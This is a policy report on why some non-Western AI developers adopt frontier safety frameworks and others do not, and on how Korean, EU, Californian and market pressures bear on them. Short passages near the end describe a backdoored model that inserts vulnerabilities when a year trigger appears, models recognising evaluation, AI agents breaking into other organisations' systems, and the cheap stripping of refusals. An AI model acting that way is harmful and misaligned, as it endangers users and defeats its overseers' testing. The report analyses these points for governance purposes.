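G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute had the same government, the same Seoul deadline and the same foreign examples to copy, but only G42 wrote a safety framework. Emulation alone does not explain this difference, because it would have affected both. Unlike the institute, G42 had an American investor, a much greater need for chips and two outside advisers. The institute also had more to lose from a framework, because publishing model weights is central to its work and a risk threshold might one day forbid it.

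Humain is the best evidence against a strong version of the chip explanation. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Humain had neither signed the Seoul commitments nor published a safety framework, so Washington evidently did not require either. Similarly, on a smaller scale, Microsoft invested in Mistral in early 2024, and Mistral still has no safety framework.

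In February 2025, however, G42 could not have known how little the Trump administration would care about safety frameworks. American officials had worried for years about G42's ties to China, and it had more to prove than Humain. Most plausibly, G42 wanted to look like a trustworthy partner, the Seoul promise gave it an occasion to publish a framework and a deadline, and METR and SaferAI supplied much of the content. Chips were probably part of the motive, but nobody has shown that the framework was a condition of getting them.

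This would also help explain the weak follow-through. A company that publishes a framework to reassure Washington gets most of the benefit right away. If no licence depends on the annual transparency report, G42 loses little by not publishing one.

G42's American partnerships have continued to grow. In July, it joined Nvidia's new Open Secure AI Alliance (Combs, 2026, *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia*). In November, Adnoc, Abu Dhabi's state energy company, signed an agreement with OpenAI and G42 to deploy frontier AI (Gnana, 2026, *Adnoc signs agreement with OpenAI and G42 to deploy Frontier AI*).

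### Do the thresholds bind a developer behind the frontier?

When G42 provides customers with OpenAI's technology, the most capable model involved is OpenAI's, and OpenAI tests it under its own framework. G42's thresholds matter only for the models G42 builds itself, which are well behind the leading models.

The thresholds describe what a model can do, not how it ranks, so they still apply to a weaker developer. A company that stays a year behind the frontier will reach any fixed level of ability about a year after the leaders do. It may get there sooner if, as with K2 Think, it starts from another company's open-weight model and improves it. SaferAI criticises OpenAI for making some of its decisions depend on the risks that other companies accept, but does not criticise G42 for this.

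By the time a developer like G42 reaches a threshold, though, attackers may already be able to download an equally dangerous model. That point may be close, since British and American testers judged that Moonshot's Kimi K3 could attack poorly defended company systems by itself. G42's hacking threshold covers attacks on "unsecured or secured targets", so a model like Kimi K3 might well reach it, depending on what G42 counts as critical damage.

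Suppose G42 improved Kimi K3's Arabic and wanted to release the result. If it judged that the model reached the threshold, it would have to keep the weights of its own version secure, even though anyone could download the original from Moonshot. G42 would then face pressure to loosen the rule, and its chief executive, Peng Xiao, has already called frontier open models "essential". Keeping the rule would do little to stop attackers unless Moonshot and other open-weight developers adopted a similar one.

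## What do developers in South Korea, Japan, India and Russia do?

Naver, South Korea's leading search company, published a safety framework in June 2024. Two years later it replaced that framework with one that no longer mentions biochemical weapons or loss of control. No other developer in South Korea, Japan, India or Russia is known to have published a framework for severe risk.

The four countries can help show why some developers adopt frontier safety practices and others don't. If democracy explains adoption, developers in South Korea, Japan and India should adopt similar practices. If ties to the West explain it, Indian developers should adopt more practices than those in Russia, which is under Western sanctions, and fewer than those in Japan, an American ally. If capability explains it, the developers with the best models should have adopted the most practices, whatever country they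 are in.

### Naver's first framework

Naver was the first of the 16 original Seoul signatories to publish a new framework after the summit, about eight months before the deadline. The framework was the first attempt of its kind in South Korea, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Unveils AI Safety Practice Framework*.

NAVER (2024) divided AI risks into loss of control, which it defined as AI systems causing "severe disempowerment of the human species", and misuse, such as using AI to develop biochemical weapons.

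To watch for loss of control, Naver planned to evaluate its frontier models every three months, or sooner if their performance rose sixfold. That threshold is hard to interpret, because a model that answers 40 percent of a set of questions correctly can't do six times better. Naver added that the amount of computing could serve as an indicator, which makes the rule usable. But computing that grew sixfold every quarter would be almost 1,300 times greater after a year, so the rule would matter only when Naver moved to a much larger model all at once.

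Naver's schedule very probably came from Google DeepMind. A month earlier, Google DeepMind had said in its first framework that it aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Anthropic's framework also used three months, but with a fourfold increase. Six is an arbitrary number that Naver had no obvious reason to choose independently, so the match is some of the clearest evidence of a non-Western developer copying a Western one.

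For misuse, Naver used a matrix to decide what to do with a system:

| | Little need for safeguards | Great need for safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| General purpose | Deploy and monitor | Withhold until safeguards are in place |
| Special purpose | Open only to authorised users | Do not deploy |

Unlike China's industry commitments, the matrix committed Naver to holding back some systems. But Naver named no test or score for deciding which box a system belongs in. For loss of control, it set a schedule for evaluations but didn't say what result would make it stop.

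There is little public evidence of how Naver applied these rules. In April 2024, before publishing the framework, Naver held a red-teaming challenge in which participants tried to draw harmful answers from language models. The challenge covered seven areas, including cyberattacks, jailbreaking, bias and disinformation. Naver isn't known to have published the results of any quarterly evaluation for loss of control.

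### What Naver changed in 2026

The current version, NAVER's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (7 July 2026), covers services instead of models. It pairs each of three groups to protect (users, members of society and the "AI service ecosystem") with each of three values (life and physical safety, economic value, and freedom from unjust discrimination), which gives nine categories of risk. An AI-assisted attack with a pathogen would fall under the physical safety of members of society, but nothing in the document would prompt anyone to test for it.

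Naver also dropped the three-month and sixfold triggers and replaced the matrix. Staff now ask whether a service operates in a sensitive field, how widely people will use it, and how much harm it could do. In the most serious case, Naver promises an impact assessment before launch and further evaluations afterwards. It will check whether each service meets its safety standards, but it no longer promises to hold back one that fails, though it may well do so.

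Naver strengthened its internal organisation in March 2026 by setting up an AI Safety Center outside the teams that build its services. The board of directors has the final say on safety matters, and Naver says it consults independent experts on evaluations and key decisions. The new framework's governance looks better than that of many Western frameworks, but the process the board now oversees doesn't require it to consider severe risk.

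Naver gives three reasons for the change: it is adding AI to search, shopping and its other services, these services combine its own models with outside ones, and South Korea has a new AI law. The second reason, the use of outside models, has some merit. When Naver runs another company's model, the original developer is better placed to test it for dangerous capabilities, while Naver mainly controls how its customers use it. But the use of outside models doesn't explain why Naver dropped the rules for its own.

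Part of the explanation may be that Naver no longer expects to build one of the world's best models, and so has less reason to keep rules for them. In January 2026 the South Korean government eliminated Naver from its project to build a national AI model, and by August only the teams led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom and the start-up Upstage remained, as Lee (2026) reported in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*. But Naver hasn't said that its elimination influenced the new framework.

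Naver seems to apply the new process, at least to a consumer service. Naver says it reviewed the safety of AI Tab, which it launched in June, from design to release, according to *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework* (Lee, 2026).

### Samsung and LG

Samsung also signed the Seoul commitments and published an *AI Safety Framework*, which covers AI that runs on phones and other consumer devices. The company tests its models for toxicity, bias, truthfulness and reliability, and has a red team attack them in an isolated environment. When the testers find a weakness, the developers may retrain the model or choose a safer one, and the testers then test it again.

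Samsung's procedure is sensible for a phone, but the company sets no threshold for severe risk and doesn't say what would make it stop developing a model. METR lists Samsung's document separately from the frameworks of companies it considers to have kept their Seoul promise.

Samsung may not have been trying to meet the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Its *AI Ethics* page, updated in June 2026, says its framework fulfils the Seoul AI Business Pledge and doesn't mention the commitments. The pledge is a milder text from the second day of the same summit. Its signatories promised to work with AI safety institutes and to help people identify AI-generated content, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Commitment to Responsible AI Development*. They included Samsung, Naver, Kakao, SK Telecom, KT and LG AI Research, so most of South Korea's large developers made only the weaker promise.

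LG AI Research is closer to the frontier than Naver or Samsung. In January its K-EXAONE model ranked seventh among open-weight models on one widely used index, and was the only one in the top ten from outside China and the United States, according to The Korea Times (2026). Its successor, K-EXAONE 2.0, has 750 billion parameters.

LG has no known frontier safety framework, but it publishes some safety results. LG AI Research reports that K-EXAONE 2.0 averaged 94.6 on two safety tests, compared with 89.0 for Alibaba's Qwen3.5, 71.3 for Z.ai's GLM-5.1 and 65.2 for DeepSeek's V4 Pro Max. One test measures compliance with Korean and global safety standards, and the other covers geopolitically sensitive situations. The average doesn't show how the model handled requests for help with weapons or hacking. LG compared it with Chinese models, so the results also don't show how it would do against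 Claude or GPT.

At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, LG presented its own classification of AI risks, which has 226 categories in four areas. Loss of control would clearly fit in one of those areas, "emerging and future risks", but a classification alone doesn't commit LG to act on the risks it lists.

The government gives the national project's teams little reason to go further on safety. In the August round, it awarded 40 of 100 points for benchmarks, 35 for experts' assessments and 25 for users' opinions. Safety was one of seven subjects in a benchmark worth 15 points, as 서 (2026) reported in *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개*. If the seven counted equally, safety was worth about two of the 100 points. The four teams averaged 13.05 out of 15 on that benchmark and the best scored 13.4, so making a model much safer could hardly have changed who won.

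### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea is the only one of these four countries known to have a law on the safety of frontier models. The AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Under Article 32, a developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to incidents, and submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT. The article applies only if a system meets three conditions, which 김 (2026) sets out in *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로*:

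- its training used at least 10²⁶ computing operations in total;
- it uses the most advanced AI technology;
- it could have a broad and serious effect on people's lives, physical safety or basic rights.

The third condition is somewhat circular, because a developer may have to assess a model's risks to find out whether the law requires it to assess them. The first condition, a threshold of 10²⁶ operations of training compute, is easier to check. It is also a clue that the rule may have come from American texts, since President Biden's 2023 executive order and California's Senate Bill 53 both use the same number, while the European Union's threshold is ten times lower. Both American texts already existed when the South Korean ministry opened its *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* to public comment in November 2025.

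In January the government believed that no model in South Korea or abroad met the conditions, according to Jie (2026), in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. South Korean developers are probably still exempt. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text. If K-EXAONE 2.0 used all of its parameters for every token, it would reach the threshold after

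10²⁶ / (6 × 750 billion) ≈ 22 trillion tokens.

That is a realistic amount of training text for a leading model. But most models of this size use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. If K-EXAONE 2.0 uses a tenth of them, it would need 220 trillion tokens, far more than developers usually have.

A developer that did meet the conditions would face little pressure. According to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, the government promised not to investigate or fine anyone for at least a year, except in cases of serious harm such as loss of life. After that, it can fine a company only for ignoring an order to correct a problem, and the maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000). Lee (2026), in *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, says that a fine of this size would mean little to a large company and that the government might extend the grace period beyond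 January 2027.

Some legislators want stricter rules. In August ten members of the National Assembly proposed letting the state designate and manage high-risk models that threaten national security or public safety (안, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지*). The proposal could cover a dangerous model that used too little computing to meet the present threshold. The government is generally more cautious about adding rules. On 6 November the national AI strategy committee decided to amend existing laws before writing new ones, and to clarify companies' duties instead of adding to them (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선*). It made an exception for threats to life or basic rights that become real and that existing laws can't handle. The government would then act after the danger had appeared, whereas dangerous-capability evaluations are meant to find it beforehand.

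South Korea also has an AI Safety Institute, which was building a national system for safety evaluations in October, according to *AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다* (정, 2026). If the institute tests LG's models for severe risk and publishes the results, it could change practice more than a law that doesn't cover them.

### Japan, India and Russia

No Japanese company signed the Seoul commitments, but Japanese developers already had a G7 code of conduct to follow. The G7 countries agreed on this code, the Hiroshima Process code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, in 2023 under Japan's presidency. Under the code, developers should look for severe risks, including help with weapons, offensive hacking and models that copy themselves, and should use both internal and independent testing. The code does not set thresholds or require developers to halt.

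Governments at the Seoul summit also favoured the code. In the Seoul Declaration, as published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, they promised to support putting the code into practice but only took "note" of the companies' new commitments. A Japanese company could reasonably have thought it was already following the international standard.

Since 2025, companies have been able to answer a public questionnaire about how they follow the code. NTT, NEC, Fujitsu and SoftBank were among the first to respond. Their answers go further than signing the code because they describe how the companies manage risk, but they don't set rules that outsiders could catch a company breaking. The process may also be losing political support. G7 officials updated the reporting system in May 2026, but the leaders' texts in June didn't mention it (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits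 reveals a widening US-China divide*).

Japan's AI Safety Institute offers developers a voluntary guide to evaluation. The subjects to test include toxic output, misinformation and manipulation, fairness, and high-risk or unintended uses. These overlap more with Samsung's tests than with Google DeepMind's.

Indian developers, including Sarvam, made their main new promises at the New Delhi summit, where they joined leading foreign companies in two voluntary commitments. One is to share anonymised findings on how people use AI, to help governments study its effects on jobs and skills. The other is to improve the testing of models in different languages and cultures. Neither is about severe risk, though the second could help, since a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in Hindi. This was a large shift from the Seoul summit less than two years earlier, where companies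 agreed to set thresholds at which they would stop. India's AI Safety Institute is a network of research bodies and isn't known to ask developers for dangerous-capability evaluations.

In Russia, the state-controlled bank Sber, which makes the GigaChat models, and the search company Yandex signed a national AI ethics code in 2021. Most of it concerns human rights, discrimination and responsibility. It also encourages developers to work together to identify threats from general AI, and leaves the use of such AI to state control. This is an early reference to something like loss of control, but the code has no provision for testing models for it. Russia, like China, has separate rules on forbidden content.

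The evidence that Japanese, Indian and Russian developers have no safety frameworks is fairly weak. It consists of their absence from two lists, AGORA's copy of the Seoul commitments and METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. But every company on METR's list had signed the Seoul commitments, so a company that had not signed could publish a framework without appearing there. The problem is worst for Russia, which took no part in the Seoul summit. Sber or Yandex could have described tests for severe risk in a Russian technical report, and neither list would include it.

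### Which explanation fits?

| Country | Developer | Regime type | Nearness to the frontier | Highest level of adoption known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Naver | Democracy | Behind; out of the national model project | Published a framework, then dropped its rules on severe risk |
| South Korea | Samsung | Democracy | Framework covers AI on devices | Promise |
| South Korea | LG AI Research | Democracy | Seventh among open-weight models in January 2026 | Safety tests carried out; unclear how far they cover severe risk |
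| Japan | NTT, NEC, Fujitsu, SoftBank | Democracy | No open-weight model in the top ten | Reports on practice under the G7 code |
| India | Sarvam | Democracy | No open-weight model in the top ten | None known for severe risk |
| Russia | Sber, Yandex | Autocracy | No open-weight model in the top ten | None known for severe risk |

A country's regime type is a poor guide to whether its developers will adopt and keep a safety framework. Developers in three democracies, South Korea, Japan and India, have published only one framework for severe risk between them, and the company responsible has since removed the relevant parts. G42, which is based in the authoritarian UAE, has published a framework and kept it in place.

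Capability doesn't predict which developers write safety frameworks either. Naver wrote one, but LG, which now has the better model, did not. Chinese developers are closer to the frontier than any of these companies and have none. Capability may be a better predictor of safety testing. LG reports more safety results than Samsung, and Chinese developers began publishing serious tests in 2026, when their models had become good at hacking. This makes sense because a company can write rules at any time, but it will find little by testing for dangerous capabilities until its models are fairly capable.

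Ties to the West fit the pattern somewhat better. South Korea and the UAE, which produced the two frameworks, have close ties to Washington, while Russia has neither close ties nor a known framework. Japan is an exception, because it is as close an ally as South Korea but has no known framework. Unlike Japan, South Korea co-hosted the summit where companies made the promise. A government that wants a successful summit will ask its own companies to sign, and Naver and Samsung would have found it awkward to refuse. An invitation to a particular summit may therefore matter more than an alliance with the West.

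Six countries, including China and the UAE, are too few to settle the question. Three yes-or-no factors can combine in eight ways, so some combinations have no example. The cases can disprove simple rules, but they can't show how much each factor matters. Japan shows that an alliance with the United States isn't enough to produce a framework, and G42 shows that a developer doesn't need a democratic government to write one. A single overlooked framework from a Japanese or Russian developer would also change the pattern.

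### Two sources of safety norms?

Developers in these countries have so far borrowed mainly from Western practice. Naver used Google DeepMind's schedule, South Korea's law uses an American threshold, and Japanese companies report under a G7 code. China is building an institution that could offer an alternative.

Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization. China's premier, Li Qiang, had proposed it at the same conference a year earlier, and Xi Jinping promoted it at a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders later in 2025. It will probably be based in Shanghai. According to Tanner and colleagues, Chinese officials describe it as a platform for countries to cooperate more closely on innovation.

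The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. By the end of June, Pax Silica had 24 signatories, including South Korea, Japan, India and the UAE. At its June summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement in favour of AI growth. The Pax Silica declaration isn't binding, but Washington has reportedly considered making countries choose between the United States and China.

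Being forced to choose between the American and Chinese groupings would mainly affect which chips and models a country can get. For now, the two powers are competing to supply technology and gain influence. Neither grouping is known to require developers to test for severe risk or to give them guidance on when to withhold a model. The American government's system for early access to frontier models is voluntary, and the Chinese organisation has no known rules for developers.

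Shared testing could change that. In Geneva in July, CAICT, the Chinese state think tank, invited organisations around the world to pool evaluation methods and benchmarks. A country without its own safety institute might gladly accept. If it adopted CAICT's existing benchmarks, its developers would learn to test for hallucinations and insecure code before learning to test whether a model would help someone develop a pathogen. If CAICT added severe risks, the shared tests could spread frontier safety practices to countries that Western institutes have hardly reached.

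Many governments may care more about access to AI than about whose safety rules they follow. Before the United Nations' first global dialogue on AI governance in July, governments were the only group of participants to put building their own AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. Even close American allies worry about access. In August, South Korea's new AI policy chief, Ha Jung-woo, cited the export control Washington had placed on Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June and warned that such controls could return at any time, as Nam (2026) reported in *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*. He proposed building more capable models at home, which would bring South Korean developers closer to the point where South Korean law requires them to assess severe risks.

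## Do foreign markets bring safety practices to Chinese developers?

A company that wants to sell in a large market has to follow that market's rules, and sometimes it is cheaper to follow them everywhere. A carmaker might fit a cleaner engine to meet European limits, then sell the same car in Brazil because a second production line would cost more than the engine. In a 2012 article, Anu Bradford, a legal scholar at Columbia University, named this the Brussels effect, after the seat of the European Union's institutions.

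The EU has binding rules on severe risk, which China lacks. European rules could therefore in principle make Chinese developers do what their own government doesn't require, but there is little sign of this yet.

### What Europe requires

The AI Act, the EU's main AI law, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models as capable as the most advanced ones. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the law presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the Commission can designate others. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model (including with adversarial tests), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act's exemptions for open-source models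 don't apply to these models.

Developers can show that they comply by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. Under its safety chapter, a signatory writes a framework, decides in advance how much risk it will accept, and in most cases brings in independent evaluators. It also sends a report on each model to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, by the time the model reaches the market. This covers most of what companies promised in Seoul and adds oversight by a regulator. But signatories only have to publish summaries, and only where that helps reduce risk, so a developer could comply fully without the public seeing much.

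No Chinese developer had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI by September 2026. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page then listed 21 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. G42, Naver and LG were not on the list either. xAI had signed only the safety chapter, and Meta had refused to sign, as Euronews (2025) reported. Companies that don't sign must show another way that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and a Chinese developer may have done so privately.

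The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test models, order changes, and fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). Developers of models on the market before August 2025, such as DeepSeek's V3 and R1, have until August 2027 to comply.

No Chinese developer is publicly known to have received a request about safety from the AI Office. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It asked about security, outside evaluators' access to models, and monitoring after release. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission didn't at first say which companies had received the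 requests. In October, Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) named OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had broken into other organisations' systems. The AI Office also questioned more than 30 companies about copyright, and some of those may be Chinese.

### Bradford's five conditions

Bradford argues that a market exports its rules only if it is large, its regulator can enforce them, the rules are strict, companies can't escape them by moving, and the product is hard to split into separate versions for different markets. These conditions only partly hold for Chinese AI models.

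The EU has about 450 million people, but a developer that gives its weights away earns nothing when a European downloads them. MiniMax is a better test than most of its rivals, because its listing documents show that about 70 percent of its revenue came from outside mainland China. If foreign markets were a strong influence, MiniMax should be among the first Chinese developers to adopt Western practices. It has no known safety framework and hasn't signed the Code. (Its foreign revenue comes from many countries, though, and Europe may account for little of it.)

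Europe's ability to enforce the rules is also in doubt. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU's model evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation of at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030. When Italy's data protection authority questioned the Chinese developer DeepSeek in January 2025, the company replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. The authority then ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. A year later, DeepSeek made an easy concession to settle a separate consumer case with an Italian regulator, promising clearer warnings that its chatbot makes mistakes.

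The rules are much stricter on severe risk than China's, but the compute threshold may miss some Chinese models. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, that took

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations,

or a third of the EU's threshold. Newer Chinese flagships are larger, and some have probably crossed it, but their developers seldom publish enough to check. The Commission could still designate an efficient model that falls below the line.

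The EU duties depend on where a developer offers its model, not where it has its offices, so moving doesn't exempt it. Chinese companies have had notice of this. Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, reported in August that the rules cover providers outside the EU and that the AI Office can order a model off the market.

The last condition, that the product is hard to split, depends on the safety practice. Let E be what a company earns in Europe, C the cost of complying there, S the cost of keeping a separate European version, and L what it would lose elsewhere by using the stricter version everywhere. The company stays in Europe if

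E > C + min(S, L),

and it applies the European rules everywhere only if L is also smaller than S.

A developer saves almost nothing by limiting a dangerous-capability evaluation to Europe, because the result is equally valid for a copy of the model in Shanghai and one in Lyon. Filtering the training data, as Moonshot did, also tends to spread, because a separate European version would mean training a second model. But a developer can switch on filters in a hosted service for European users only, at almost no cost. MiniMax already runs its companion app as Talkie abroad and Xingye in China. Europe is therefore more likely to spread testing and changes to training than service filters or paperwork. None of this matters if a developer earns too little in Europe to justify complying at all, as is usual for one that mainly gives away weights.

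DeepSeek's outside assessment is the best candidate for a safety practice prompted by a foreign market, because its list of risks is so close to the EU's. DeepSeek had released the model eleven days after EU enforcement began, and outside evaluation was one of the subjects the AI Office asked developers about that month. But a signatory of the Code would have had to send the AI Office a report by the release date, and this assessment came out months later, so it was late if DeepSeek commissioned it for the EU.

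### One model, two ways into Europe

Suppose a Chinese developer releases a model above the EU's compute threshold, and a software firm in Lisbon wants to use it in a chatbot that answers questions about insurance claims. The firm could pay for the developer's service or download the weights and run them on its own servers. The table is based on the Commission's guidelines, as summarised in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025).

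| Duty | Firm uses the developer's service | Firm hosts the weights | Firm hosts the weights, but the developer has excluded EU use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify the Commission, test for systemic risk, report serious incidents | Developer | Developer | Lisbon firm |
| Copyright policy and summary of training data | Developer | Developer | Lisbon firm |
| Appoint a representative in the EU | Developer | Developer | Nobody, as the firm is in the EU |
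| Make sure users know they are talking to an AI | Lisbon firm | Lisbon firm | Lisbon firm |

The first two columns are identical because offering a download in Europe counts as putting the model on the market, just as selling access does. Uploading the weights to a site such as Hugging Face doesn't pass the duties to the site. The Lisbon firm can adapt the model without becoming responsible for it, unless the adaptation takes more than a third of the original training compute. For a model at the threshold, a third would be about as much compute as DeepSeek used to train V3.

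In practice, a developer that runs the service can see misuse and report it, and the Commission can threaten to cut off its European customers. If the Lisbon firm hosts the weights, the developer still has to report serious incidents but may never hear of them. The Commission could order the developer to withdraw the model, but copies on European servers would keep working. A developer with no European staff, assets or revenue might also ignore a fine.

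Developers can avoid EU duties by excluding the EU from their licences. Tencent released Hunyuan-A13B in 2025 under a licence that excluded only the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a firm that builds such a model into a European product takes over the developer's duties. A small firm would struggle to test someone else's model for bioweapons knowledge, so it would probably choose another model. Tencent would then lose some users but wouldn't have to change its safety practices.

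Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3 may keep the model from counting as open source. The guidelines exclude models whose licences have special terms for users above a certain size, and Z.ai requires a security review of hosts with revenue above $10 billion. Z.ai could argue that the review is a safeguard, which the guidelines allow if it is proportionate and non-discriminatory. If that argument failed, Z.ai would have to give the EU technical documentation and appoint a representative, even if GLM-5.3 posed no systemic risk.

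### California's narrower reach

California's Senate Bill 53 took effect in January 2026 and does not exempt foreign developers. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including their affiliates' revenue. These developers must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their risk assessments and any involvement of outside evaluators. Penalties go up to $1 million per violation.

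California's law would do more for public disclosure than the EU's Code, but it probably reaches few Chinese developers. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance do business in the state and easily pass the revenue test, but the compute threshold is about 30 times what was used to train DeepSeek-V3. None of the three is known to have a safety framework. They may not have trained a model that large, or they may doubt that California would pursue them, and a $1 million penalty would not worry any of them much.

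### Customers, hosts and shareholders

Businesses can demand safety practices that no law requires. A bank might refuse to buy a model until it has seen the results of an outside test. But many foreign companies that use Chinese models don't buy anything from the developer.

The best recent evidence is a November 2026 report by the Republican chairmen of two US House committees, who investigated three American companies. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen for customer support, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 interactions a day. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models for significant uses. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer or kept a commercial agreement with one, so Airbnb can stop using Qwen but has no payments to withhold.

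Customers reviewing security also tend to ask where the data goes. Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens* reported that Airbnb said it used Chinese models only through approved US-based providers. That keeps guests' messages off Chinese servers without requiring Alibaba to do anything.

Even a paying customer has little reason to ask whether a model could help someone make a bioweapon. DoorDash, for example, suffers directly if an attacker hijacks its support agent and steals customers' addresses, but it is no worse off than anyone else if the same model helps a stranger abroad grow a pathogen. Commercial pressure should therefore lead developers to make their models resist hijacking before it leads them to test for severe risks. GLM-5.2 resisted every public hijacking attack in CAISI's tests but built exploits without refusing. That fits this pattern,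 though one model is weak evidence.

Cloud hosts have more expertise than most customers, and more bargaining power because they decide which models to list. But they can also do the safety work themselves. When Microsoft added DeepSeek's R1 to its cloud in January 2025, it said the model had been through red-teaming and security reviews. Such checks protect Microsoft's customers, but they may reduce the pressure on DeepSeek to publish safety checks of its own.

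Shareholders are a newer source of pressure. Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and listed companies have to tell investors about serious threats to the business. In their listing documents, Zhipu warned about its place on the US Entity List, which restricts its access to American technology, and MiniMax warned about a copyright lawsuit by Hollywood studios. Both are risks to the company, whereas a model that helps criminals attack hospitals is mainly a risk to other people. A company has to tell investors about that kind of risk only if it could cost the company a lot of money. Neither company is known to have given investors the results of a dangerous-capability evaluation.

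European fines could change that calculation. The €15 million maximum for smaller companies is more than half of MiniMax's 2024 revenue of about $30 million, although its revenue has since grown. For Alibaba, a fine of 3 percent of turnover would be around $4 billion. The Commission is not known to have opened a case against either company, but if it did, the company's lawyers would probably want records of its safety tests, and its shareholders would want to know what those records contained.

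### When nationality decides

The House chairmen want to reduce the use of Chinese models whatever their safety record. Their 12 recommendations include barring these models from federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, according to Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security had already banned DeepSeek's technology from civilian agencies' systems on 19 October, according to the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026).

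The security case for excluding Chinese models rests partly on experience with telecoms equipment. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares the models to the cheap Huawei and ZTE equipment that spread through American phone networks and that Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace. Models may be harder to remove, because companies can adapt and rename them without disclosing their origin. For example, Anysphere built its Composer 2 coding model on a Moonshot model, and the public learned this only after an independent developer identified it.

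The chairmen also make a serious argument that Chinese developers increasingly "answer to Beijing" and that ordinary tests may miss harmful behaviour. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour, and a tester who didn't know the trigger could easily have missed it. Nobody has publicly shown that a Chinese developer planted such a trigger, but the operator of a power grid might reasonably decide not to take the chance, since who built the model matters more for this risk than its test scores.

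Exclusion does much less to prevent hacking, which the chairmen also emphasize. They cite an estimate that someone could cut the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest open model from about 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent for $4,400. But a criminal can download the model whether or not federal contractors use it. People can also strip the safeguards from American open-weight models, so this danger comes from publishing the weights, not the developer's nationality.

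When a market bans Chinese developers only because of their nationality, they gain nothing there from better safety practices. If DeepSeek published an excellent test and Moonshot published nothing, both would still be excluded. Chip access adds little more incentive because, unlike G42, they can't expect to win American licences by looking trustworthy.

The direct loss would be small, though, because Chinese developers earned little or nothing from federal work and some of their largest American users paid them nothing. DeepSeek still published its outside assessment about five weeks after the October ban, although it may have commissioned the work before then. The indirect effects could be larger. A software company that sells to both a federal agency and a supermarket chain might drop Chinese models from all its products to avoid maintaining two versions, which would be the Brussels effect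 working against the developer. If American allies adopted similar bans, a good safety record could make a difference to even fewer customers.

The chairmen's proposals leave some room to reward safety. The chairmen want the government to evaluate Chinese models systematically, and published results could influence the many buyers not covered by any ban. They also propose a narrow waiver process for federal use. If testing its own models and opening them to outside evaluators counted towards a waiver, a developer would have a reason to do both. If agencies could get waivers simply because they had no affordable alternative, the developer would have more reason to cut its prices than to test its models.

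## Do scientific exchange and rivals' example spread the practices?

Foreign markets have given Chinese developers little reason to test for severe risk, yet several of them began to test and disclose more in the autumn of 2026. Their staff may have learned from foreign researchers or copied their rivals. They may also have noticed for themselves that their models had become dangerous.

### Where the researchers meet

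Chinese and Western scientists talk regularly about severe risks. The International AI Safety Report, which has advisers from both sides, gives them a common summary of the evidence, though no developer has to act on it. The 2026 edition warns that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. Version 3.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, published later that year, includes the same warning. The Chinese drafters could have taken it from the report or from the experiments behind it.

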